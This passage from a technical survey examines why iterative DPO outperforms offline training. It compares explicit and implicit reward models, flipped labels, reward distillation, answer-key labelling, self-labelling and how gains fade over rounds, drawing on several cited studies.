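DP3O changes the source of the labels but keeps the old answers. Zhang and colleagues also did the reverse, running three rounds in which the policy's implicit reward ranked the new answers. Finally, they ran a version of DP3O in rounds, with new answers and the explicit reward model's probabilities. Together with the earlier runs, this gives a comparison of the two ingredients:

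| Source of the preference signal | Original pairs | New answers over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels offline, implicit reward in rounds | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Explicit reward model's probabilities | 68.0% | 74.3% |

New answers added 3.5 points to the win rate when the implicit reward labelled them and 6.3 when the explicit reward model did. The explicit reward model added 4.7 points on the original pairs and 7.5 on new answers. Each change therefore seemed to help more when combined with the other, but this extra benefit is less certain than the separate effects because each win rate, measured on 2,500 test prompts, has a sampling error of up to about 1 point.

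Most of the gain from ordinary iterative DPO also depended on the labeller. Iterative DPO scored 72.7%, 5.9 points above the run with implicit labels. That run scored 3.5 points above offline DPO. Lin and colleagues' results with Gemma-2B showed a similar pattern.

The kind of reward model also mattered in offline training. Zhang and colleagues found that DP3O with $\alpha = 0$ had a lower win rate and a lower gold reward when its probabilities came from an implicit reward instead of an explicit reward model.

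Yet accuracy at ranking pairs was a poor guide to how much the policy improved. In another test, a language model judge supplied the true preferences, so they no longer had to follow the Bradley-Terry model. An explicit reward model agreed with this judge on 82.4% of pairs, and DP3O trained on the reward model's probabilities won 77.1% of comparisons with the starting model. A 2-billion-parameter chat model, prompted to choose between answers, agreed with the judge on only 52.2% of pairs, but DP3O trained on its probabilities still won 70.4%. The 30-point difference in accuracy led to a difference of less than 7 points in win rate, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models that classified preference pairs well did not necessarily generate good responses.

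### Memorising random labels

Swamy and colleagues argue that an implicit reward learns less from the same pairs because judging is easier than writing. Zhang and colleagues propose that DPO's implicit reward is too flexible and fits the noise in the labels. To test this, they replaced the training labels with coin tosses and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on them for three passes, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO.

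A model could fit these labels only by memorising them. DPO did so almost perfectly, and its training loss fell close to zero. The explicit reward model's loss stayed near 0.69, the value for random guessing. On validation pairs with genuine labels, the explicit reward model's loss also stayed near 0.69, while DPO's rose well above it. The results were similar at every value of $\beta$ tested.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit reward model and about 103 million in the DPO policy. They derive an upper bound on the error of a fitted preference model that is proportional to $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions the model could express and $n$ is the number of preference pairs. If DPO can express more functions, it may need more data to reach the same error. Because the result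 is only an upper bound and assumes a finite set of functions, it suggests the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size.

The experiment is better evidence about how fast each version memorises labels than about how many it can memorise. Both versions contain the same network of more than a billion parameters, which could probably memorise the labels in either version with enough training. DPO also memorised them over three training passes, compared with one in the main experiment, and at ten times the policy's usual learning rate. Fitting noise may therefore explain only part of the gap in the main results.

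### When the labels are wrong

If repeated rounds work because the reward model is good, they should fail with a bad one. To test this, Zhang and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in 30% or 45% of the original pairs, then fitted the reward model and trained the policies on the corrupted labels. The table shows average win rates.

| Training | No added flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
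| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO by 5.3 points, though DP3O did better than both. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO became much worse than the SFT model it started from, winning only 16.8% of comparisons against it. Offline DPO won 52.1%, so it had learned almost nothing.

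The labels in these conditions are wrong more often than the flip rates of 30% and 45%. Because the researchers drew winners at random, the answer with the lower gold reward already won about 30% of the original pairs. Flipping 30% of the labels raises that share to about 42%, and flipping 45% raises it to 48%. For close comparisons, the information in a label is roughly proportional to $(1 - 2\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of labels flipped. It therefore takes about 6 labels at 30% added noise, or 100 at 45%, to replace one label without added noise.

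Offline DPO suffers less because random flips partly cancel. For every two answers with some shared fault, one may win by mistake and the other lose, leaving the policy close to where it started. Iterative DPO first fits a reward model to these labels, which turns whatever noise is left over into a consistent rule about which answers are better. Several steps then make the mistake worse:

1. Choosing the best and worst of eight answers selects the extremes of the reward model's scores. If scores and true quality are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, the chosen answer is on average 1.4 standard deviations better than the rejected one. If the correlation is −0.1, it is 0.3 standard deviations worse.
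2. Hard labels hide how unsure the reward model is. Suppose it gives the best answer a 52% chance of beating the worst. At the start of a round with a fresh reference model, a hard label pushes the policy 25 times as strongly as the probability would.
3. The same reward model labels every round, so its errors add up instead of cancelling.

An experiment with a different kind of noise supports this explanation. Fu and Xue flipped labels at random after the labelling, and a policy with half its labels flipped stayed about level with its SFT model. These random errors had no consistent direction. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, slightly fewer flips did far more damage because they passed through a reward model first. They ran DP3O in rounds only without added noise, so it remains unclear whether using probabilities would have prevented the collapse.

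Real datasets are probably closer to the first column than to the last. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of popular preference datasets, found that a reward model scored the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs. Some of those disagreements must be the reward model's errors. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a reward model's labels matched the majority choice of human raters in 71.4% of cases. But real mistakes tend to have a pattern, such as a preference for long answers, and even offline DPO can't average those out.

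### Matching rewards and hedging between reward models

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, studied labels with exactly this kind of bias. Their method also trains offline on a reward model's output, but it matches differences in reward instead of probabilities. If $\hat r$ is the explicit reward and $\Delta$ is the difference between the winner's and loser's log ratios, the loss for each pair is

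$$\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \beta\,\Delta\big)^2$$

This gives the policy a finite target, which DPO lacks when each pair has a single hard label.

A single reward model may still be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also trained against a family of them. In principle, the policy should maximise its improvement over the reference model according to whichever reward model $r_i$ rates that improvement lowest:

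$$\max_\pi \min_i \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r_i] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big\}$$

In practice, the method trained the policy at each step to match the reward model it already matched most closely, and added a penalty that kept the policy near the reference model.

The experiments tested the methods on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. A gold reward model relabelled the pairs, and training sets of 30,000 pairs were then selected from them. The longer summary won in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the training set. The gold model preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs with a clear difference in length, so training sets that favoured short summaries were misleading. On those sets, every method that used reward distillation beat DPO, and the family of five reward models generally did best. When long summaries won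 more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did best.

The family of reward models worked because its members had different biases. Fisch and colleagues trained each one on a subset with a different share of pairs in which the longer response was preferred, so some members didn't learn the full training set's bias toward long responses. This required knowing that length was the problem. A family made from successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no improvement.

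Without a deliberate bias, the gains were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a Gemini model as judge, the policy beat its SFT model 65.8% of the time with the family of reward models, 65.6% with a single reward model and 64.2% with DPO. Zhang and colleagues tried the single-model version and found a similar pattern, with a lead over DPO of 1.3 points without added flips and 6.1 points with 30% flipped. DP3O did better in both cases, possibly because of how the two losses treat large differences in reward. Increasing the difference from 5 to 6 raises the winning probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%, but the squared loss gives that change the same weight as an increase from 0 to 1.

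Reward distillation can also run in rounds. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that learning from reward differences on new answers avoids the randomness of preference labels and can converge faster than DPO. Their analysis of iterative DPO assumes that the labeller follows the true preferences exactly, and they note that repeated training on one artificial judge can lead to overfitting. In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia also trains in rounds and restricts the reward model to a set consistent with the preferences collected so far, a safeguard similar to Fisch and colleagues' family of reward models.

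### A strong judge and a learned substitute

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, is the most serious challenge to the idea that a separate reward model helps. It used a reward model with 340 billion parameters as the gold judge, and Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as the policies. The starting policy wrote several answers to each of 120,000 user prompts. The answer the judge scored highest became the winner, and a random answer from the rest became the loser.

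The researchers trained one set of policies offline on these pairs and another set online. At every step, the online policies wrote four new answers to each prompt and learned to match their relative rewards. The rewards came from the 340B judge in some online runs and from a trained reward model in others. The researchers had fitted this reward model to the preference pairs, starting from the same network as the policy. The table shows how often each policy beat its SFT model according to the 340B judge.

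| Training | Source of labels or rewards | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 340B judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online | 340B judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online | Reward model learned from the pairs | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Online training with the 340B judge beat offline DPO, but online training with the learned reward model barely improved on the starting model and did far worse than offline DPO. During training, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, a typical case of over-optimisation. The final figures are also inflated, because the researchers used the judge to choose the best checkpoint from each run, which a developer with only the preference pairs couldn't have done.

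The second row compares online training, where the judge can label any answer, with offline training, which has only the judge's labels on old answers, so it shows the value of new outside information as well as new answers. The third row is closer to the original puzzle because offline DPO and the learned reward model used the same labels. In this experiment, DPO got much better results from them.

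### Why a learned reward model helped Pythia but not Llama

The judge's larger size may not explain the difference in results. The judge was over 40 times as large as the smaller learned reward model, but the 70B reward model, at about a fifth of the judge's size, did no better than the smaller one. In Tang and colleagues' T5 experiments, online training beat offline training even though the learned judge was only a fourteenth of the gold model's size.

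The difference between rounds and continuous online training may matter more. At every step, the Llama policies could move towards answers that the reward model overrated and then train on more of them, while the Pythia policies in Zhang and colleagues' study had only three rounds. Sun and colleagues think a few rounds are much less likely to cause this over-optimisation, but they didn't test rounds with their learned reward model. Continuous training isn't always harmful, since Tang and colleagues' online policies updated their answers at every step for 4,000 steps.

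The labels also differed. Zhang and colleagues drew winners at random, so their reward model could improve on the labels by averaging out the noise. In the NVIDIA study, the winner was always the answer with the highest judge score, so there were no random errors to correct. Consistent with this explanation, soft labels based on the judge's exact scores brought no benefit over these hard labels. An 8B policy trained offline on the exact scores, with a loss that closely resembles DP3O at $\alpha = 0$, had a win rate of 69.1%, compared with 70.5% for DPO on the hard labels.

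Offline training had another advantage in the NVIDIA study because the starting policy had written all the answers in the pairs. In the Pythia study, the answers came from an existing dataset, so new answers could improve offline DPO more. Swamy and colleagues also found that their online round helped less when their SFT model had written the original summaries.

The Llama models' answers may also have been harder to judge. These models had learned from answers by a 340-billion-parameter chat model, so their answers probably differed more subtly than Pythia's. Sun and colleagues trained each reward model for one pass, concluded that this simple approach is probably not enough, and left better training methods to future work. An 8-billion-parameter reward model can be adequate with more preparation. Kim and colleagues used a public reward model of that size, which had been trained separately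 on other preference data. It chose the winning answers in two successive rounds, and they found no sign that the policy had exploited it.

These differences make it hard to say which cause was decisive. The missing experiment is to train the Llama models with three rounds of iterative DPO, using the reward model learned from the original pairs. If this beat offline DPO, continuous optimisation would be the likely cause of the failure, and if it didn't, the quality of the reward model would be more likely.

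Sun and colleagues recommend that developers use repeated online training when they have a strong reward model or a reliable automatic check. When human labels are available, they recommend collecting new preference pairs in each round and training offline on those, as Meta did for Llama 3.

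## How the gains change from round to round

Most of the experiments described so far stopped after two or three rounds, when improvement was often slowing. The four explanations for the gains lead to different predictions about further rounds.

| Main source of the gain | What should happen over many rounds |
|---|---|
| Training on current outputs | Gains last as long as the policy's new answers include mistakes that the labeller can recognise |
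| A better-fitting separate reward model | Most of the gain comes in the first round or two, because a fixed reward model has nothing new to teach after that |
| Averaging of errors | Each round helps less than the one before, and errors common to all rounds remain |
| Stronger optimisation and longer answers | Scores rise until over-optimisation sets in, and a single round with a smaller $\beta$ does as well |

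The gains from later rounds also depend on where the preference labels come from. The policy can keep improving if the reward model is trained on new labels in every round, but if the policy ranks its own answers, further rounds may only reinforce its existing preferences.

### Retraining the reward model on new labels

According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers introduced repeated rounds of human labelling in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable on high-scoring answers, which were scarce in its training data. In each round, they collected new comparisons, retrained the reward model and restarted the policy from the SFT model. Meta also retrained its reward models on new human labels for Llama 2. Pang, Yuan and colleagues note in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* that both teams reported improvement from round to round.

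The four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues shows which parts of this procedure matter. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million and the gold model 7 billion. Each round ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a KL penalty of only 0.0001, weak enough for the policy to over-optimise easily. They measured gold scores on 2,000 instructions that the policy had not trained on, usually over eight training runs.

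In round one, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By round four, policies that had restarted from the SFT model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. The researchers varied three parts of the procedure:

| What they varied | Option | Result by round four |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used to train the reward model | All labels so far | Best, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 |
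| | A fixed-size sample from all rounds | Slightly better than the latest labels alone |
| | Latest labels only | Much better than round one |
| Reward used to train the policy | Latest reward model | About as good as the combinations below |
| | Mean score of all reward models so far | No significant gain over the latest one |
| | One model with the averaged weights of all reward models | Similar, with some difference at moderate divergence |
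| Policy at the start of each round | SFT model | Most robust |
| | A mixture of the last round's starting and final weights | Steady improvement, but still behind |
| | Latest policy | Unable to recover from over-optimisation |

The run that used only the latest labels gives the cleanest comparison. Its fourth reward model learned from 1,000 pairs, the same number as the first, and the policy again started from the SFT model. The main difference was that an already optimised policy had written the answers in those pairs. So the improvement came largely from labelling the kind of answer that optimisation produces, as the on-policy account predicts for an outdated reward model. The gold model judged every new pair, however, so the experiment doesn't show how to get more from old labels.

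A simpler advantage of pooling is that, by round four, the pooled reward model had learned from four times as many labels as the others. Wolf and colleagues connect its success to the earlier finding that more data reduces over-optimisation. They didn't compare the pooled model with one trained on 4,000 pairs of answers from the SFT model, so the benefit of pooling could come from the number of labels as well as from their spread over several policies.

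The averaging explanation does not fit these results well, because the mean score did no better than the latest reward model alone. One likely reason is that the older models had not been trained on answers like the current policy's, so they made larger errors on them. With reward models of 160 million parameters, using either the mean or the lowest score came close to the results from pooled data by the fourth round. Larger reward models may extrapolate better to unfamiliar answers, which would make the older ones worth including.

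Continuing from the latest policy did worst. It should have helped if the policy itself averaged the rewards, because a sum of rewards builds up only when each round starts where the last one ended. But after over-optimising in the second round, the continued policy had an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four, although new reward models were available to correct it. By then its outputs had become much less varied, which left PPO few different outputs to learn from. Restarting discards whatever the policy has learned and carries forward only a better reward model, which was enough in this experiment.

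Even the best configuration improved little after three rounds. Wolf and colleagues relate this to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose use changes the data they later encounter. In this theory, a reward model is stable if retraining it on the answers of a policy optimised against it gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable reward model when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. PPO generally breaks the last condition, so the theory doesn't guarantee convergence here. In the experiment, the distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores still drew apart at high divergence in the fourth round.

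### A policy and a reward model that improve together

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, also retrained the reward model each round but continued training the policy from the previous round. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on mathematics problems. Their reward model scored every step of a solution, and the lowest step score became the solution's score. In each round, they used DPO to train the policy on its best and worst solutions. They then used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, to judge the new policy's steps, and updated the reward model with these judgments.

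| | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's average accuracy on four mathematics tests | 56.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| Reward model's average score for finding wrong steps | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.4 | 80.0 |

The policy and the reward model both improved in every round. Three quarters of the policy's gain in round three came from a single test, Minerva-Math, and its accuracy on another test fell slightly. The reward model improved mainly on easier problems. Its score rose by 17 points on grade-school questions but hardly changed on the two sets of olympiad-level problems.

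It is less clear whether each model's progress depended on the other's. When the reward models weighted the votes of 64 sampled solutions, the newest one beat its predecessor by at most 1.1 points on any test. A run with the first reward model frozen would show how much the updates helped the policy, but Tu and colleagues don't report one. DeepSeek-V3 also made about 7,500 new judgments per round, so each round added information from outside the two models. The best single round in their study, which chose pairs differently, reached 64.0%, less than 2 points below the result of all three rounds.

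### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, a program can label responses by comparing the final answer with an answer key. The key remains equally reliable however much the policy changes, so if gains still slow down, a deteriorating labeller can't be the reason.

Pang and colleagues ran this experiment with Llama-2-70B-Chat. For each training question, the model wrote 20 or 30 solutions. Solutions with the correct final answer became winners, and the others became losers. Each round started from the previous round's policy, which was also the reference model, and used new solutions to the same questions. The table shows accuracy on test questions from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science), and MATH (competition mathematics).

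| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | Not run | Not run |

The gains shrink on all three tests. On GSM8K, the four rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. They removed 39%, 18%, 14% and 3% of the errors remaining at the start of each round, so the gains don't shrink just because there are fewer mistakes left to correct. The last half-point gain on ARC-Challenge could be chance, since the test has 1,172 questions.

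To check whether the second round helped only by adding data, Pang and colleagues ran one round with twice as many newly generated pairs. GSM8K accuracy reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. So roughly a third of the second round's 4.9-point gain could come from extra pairs, and the rest from updating the policy. Updating the policy means that the new solutions come from a better model, but it also loosens the KL penalty because the reference model is reset.

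Pang and colleagues' choice of penalty is some evidence against the second of these as the main cause. Under the sum-of-rewards derivation, two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one round at 0.05. They tried 0.05 when they tuned the first round and settled on 0.1, so the looser penalty presumably had no clear advantage there, but a second round added nearly 5 points. The equivalence is only approximate, because training used hard labels and stopped before the optimum.

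### Why the likelihood term mattered

The row for ordinary DPO shows how much the first round depended on the loss. On GSM8K, ordinary DPO gained 6 points from pairs that gave Pang and colleagues 17.5, and on MATH it gained nothing. They had added a term that rewards the policy for making the winning solution probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

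During training on GSM8K, the probability of the winning responses fell with ordinary DPO but rose with the extra term, which still widened the gap between winning responses and losing ones.

In the three-answer example, the likelihood term would break the tie between Policies P and Q in favour of P, because P makes the winner far more probable. The term also keeps raising the winner's probability after DPO has nearly stopped doing so. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and a solution of 200 tokens, DPO at first pushes the winner's log probability up ten times as hard as the likelihood term does. The two pushes are about equal once the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by 3.

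Raising the probability of the winning solutions isn't enough. A model trained only to imitate them reached 65.2% on GSM8K, because losing solutions resemble winning ones and became more probable too. Starting DPO from such a model didn't help either, and scored 60.3%. For tasks like these, the measured advantage of repeated rounds over one round of DPO can therefore vary greatly depending on whether the single round includes the likelihood term.

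### Running out of useful mistakes

A question can supply a preference pair only if the sampled solutions include both a right and a wrong one. If the policy solves a question 90% of the time, thirty attempts include at least one of each 96% of the time. At 99% accuracy this falls to 26%, and at 99.9% to 3%. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs dropped from about 20,000 in round one to 11,000 in round two and 5,000 in round three, because the policy made fewer mistakes on its training questions.

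The on-policy account predicts this stopping point, but it can't be the only one. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in rounds three and four to produce more wrong solutions. Each round still supplied 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, yet accuracy levelled off. They suggest that the limit comes from reusing a fixed set of questions, from which the policy eventually learns all it can.

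Tu and colleagues found a similar limit using answer keys and a stronger starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had nearly stopped improving after three rounds. They then raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for rounds four and five and to 1.2 for round six, and the more varied solutions brought further gains. The final model averaged 48.2% on five mathematics tests, up from 32.0%. Three comparison models, two trained with reinforcement learning and one with iterative DPO, scored between 47.0% and 48.8%. These differences are small, since one more correct answer on AIME24, the shortest test, raises a model's average by about 0.7 points.

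Another of their measurements suggests why variety matters. Qwen2.5-7B's most likely solution was correct on 64.2% of MATH problems before one round of DPO with answer keys and 74.2% after. The chance that at least one of eight sampled solutions was correct barely changed, going from 87.8% to 87.6%. DPO had mostly taught the model to choose solutions it could already produce. A model that improves this way gets closer to the best of its own samples each round, so its gains shrink unless the samples themselves improve.

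The gains also depend on the starting model. A single round barely changed Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score rose from 25.4% to 26.5% with the best choice of pairs. Tu and colleagues think this is because Llama, unlike Qwen, didn't already tend to check its work and go back over mistakes.

### Policies that label their own answers

Answer keys supply outside information, even if every round reuses it, but a policy that labels its own answers gets none after the original preference pairs. The best-known example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which a model answers new prompts each round, is prompted to judge its answers, and trains on those judgements with ordinary DPO. Pang and colleagues describe the method as bringing clear gains in following general instructions but only modest ones in reasoning. The model's judgements are probably less reliable on reasoning problems, because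 language models find it hard to recognise a correct solution without an answer key.

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from a model already trained with DPO and ran iterative DPO, using the implicit reward to label preferences. They called the method DICE.

With exact optimisation, the result of this procedure follows from a short calculation. Let $\pi_0$ be the SFT model and $\pi_1$ the offline DPO policy. In DICE the implicit reward for the next round compares the two most recent policies, so

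$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_{t-2}}, \qquad \pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1}\, e^{r_t/\beta} = \pi_{t-1}\cdot\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_{t-2}}$$

Each round multiplies the probabilities by the same ratio as the round before. After $T$ rounds, counting the original DPO run as the first,

$$\pi_T \propto \pi_0 \left(\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right)^{T}$$

Offline DPO with a penalty of $\beta/T$ would lead to the same policy. In this idealised case, self-labelling only strengthens the optimisation, and nothing in the process stops it before one answer has all the probability.

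Self-labelling improves the policy if offline DPO moved it in the right direction but stopped too early. In the three-answer example, one round raises the probability that Policy P gives the best answer, A, from 0.81 to 0.93. But the same procedure raises the probability that Policy Q gives the untested answer, C, from 0.90 to 0.998. When offline DPO has moved the policy in the wrong direction, as it did with Q, self-labelling makes the policy worse without any sign that it is doing so.

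Chen and colleagues found one such wrong direction in practice. When the plain implicit reward chose the pairs, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. They therefore subtracted a penalty for length before ranking the answers:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

They chose $\alpha$ so that winners and losers had nearly the same average length. At $\alpha = 0.023$, the average difference fell to 21 characters, with the losers now longer. Unlike the length term that Liu and colleagues added to the DPO loss, this correction changes only which pairs the policy is trained on, so a developer can set $\alpha$ without trial training runs.

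DICE also mixes some of the original preference pairs into every round, a technique called experience replay. The answers in those pairs are less like the policy's current ones, but their labels don't depend on the policy. Both changes depart from the simple method of repeating the same round, and they limit how far the policy's own errors can affect its training.

With these changes, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and by 9.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Chen and colleagues report that DICE did better than prompting the model to judge its own answers and was competitive with explicit reward models trained on the same data. Lin and colleagues had gained much less from implicit labels with Gemma-2B. The larger models and the length correction may each explain part of the difference. The benchmark also corrects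 for length, which gives an advantage to a policy that stops favouring long answers.

### When repeated DPO amplifies a habit

A score that rises in every round may show only that training keeps pushing the model in one direction. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests this with a labelling rule that ignores quality. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers first used DPO to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a slight tendency, such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone or cynicism about people. In every later cycle, they marked an answer from the latest model as better than one from the initial model. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version of a product.

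When each cycle continued from the previous model, the tendency usually grew. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone became much stronger, and extreme in some runs. Cynicism grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew at all. The same pattern appeared when the losing answers came from the model of two cycles earlier. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the tendency mostly stayed the same.

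The usual account of DPO's optimum doesn't explain this difference. Because winners come from $\pi_{t-1}$ and losers from $\pi_0$, the reward that best fits the labels is $\log(\pi_{t-1}/\pi_0)$. If $s_t = \log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$ measures how far training has moved an answer's log probability, exact optimisation gives, apart from a constant for each prompt,

$$s_t = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)\, s_{t-1} \;\;\text{(continuing)}, \qquad s_t = \frac{1}{\beta}\, s_{t-1} \;\;\text{(restarting)}$$

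At $\beta = 0.1$, restarting would make almost no difference, since the movement would grow by a factor of 11 per cycle without restarts and 10 with them.

The difference is probably due to how little each cycle trained the model. After the first cycle, the main runs used at most 160 pairs, and the model saw each pair once. Such a short run can move the model only a small distance. These distances add up without restarts, but with restarts every cycle moves the model about the same distance from the same point. The one exception fits this explanation, because the tendency grew despite the restarts when the researchers used a much larger dataset and kept the learning rate constant, though it stopped growing after the second cycle. A developer who restarts but trains for a long time in each round may therefore get less protection than the main result suggests.

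Contrast between winners and losers also seems to be necessary for the tendency to grow. When a model repeatedly learned to imitate its own free-form documents without restarts, the researchers found no significant growth. With restarts, only 12 of 270 such runs showed any. Imitation copies a model's tendencies with some loss, while DPO pushes each new model further from the initial model than its predecessor was.

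GPT-4o-mini, the judge in these experiments, still rated most of the amplified DPO models as coherent, but their sentences became very short. The evaluation used only 12 prompts per tendency, and all the DPO runs used the same 4-billion-parameter model. Even so, the experiments show that a tendency can grow steadily over several rounds without a labeller that can assess quality. If a benchmark's judge gives higher scores to outputs with that tendency, as many judges do for longer outputs, the growth will look like improvement.

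### When the gains stop

Gains slow after about the same number of rounds under very different labellers. Wolf and colleagues saw diminishing gains after three rounds with new labels, and Tu and colleagues saw near-convergence after three rounds with answer keys. A slowdown alone is therefore weak evidence of its cause, and what the labeller was doing when gains slowed is more useful evidence.

When answer keys provide the labels, the reward-model explanation accounts for only part of how the gains change across rounds. The keys contained the same information in every round, yet rounds two and three added 8 points on GSM8K. The policy evidently couldn't learn all of it from one set of its own solutions and needed new ones that showed what it still got wrong, which fits the on-policy account. Lin and colleagues used an explicit reward model and got nearly all of the gain in the first round,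 which suggests that the policy had little left to learn from a fixed labeller. They also used a much smaller policy and a different kind of task, so the comparison isn't a direct test.

Averaging out errors would also make the gains shrink. If each round's errors are independent, their typical size after averaging falls by 29% with the second round, then by a further 13% and 8% of the original size with the third and fourth. But the gains on GSM8K also shrank, even though its labels came from answer keys and contained few mistakes to average out. At most, the rounds there averaged out errors from fitting the labels with DPO.

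Over-optimisation is easier to identify, because true quality falls instead of levelling off. It appeared in Wolf and colleagues' continued policies and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 45% of labels flipped, where every round after the first made the policy worse. To detect it, a developer has to check each round against an outside standard, such as new human comparisons.

The right response depends on the cause of the slowdown. If few questions still produce both right and wrong answers, harder questions or more varied sampling may restart the gains. If the labeller's scores keep rising but results on the outside standard don't improve, more sampling will reinforce the labeller's errors in the policy. The developer then needs new labels, and restarting from the SFT model may work better than repairing the latest policy.
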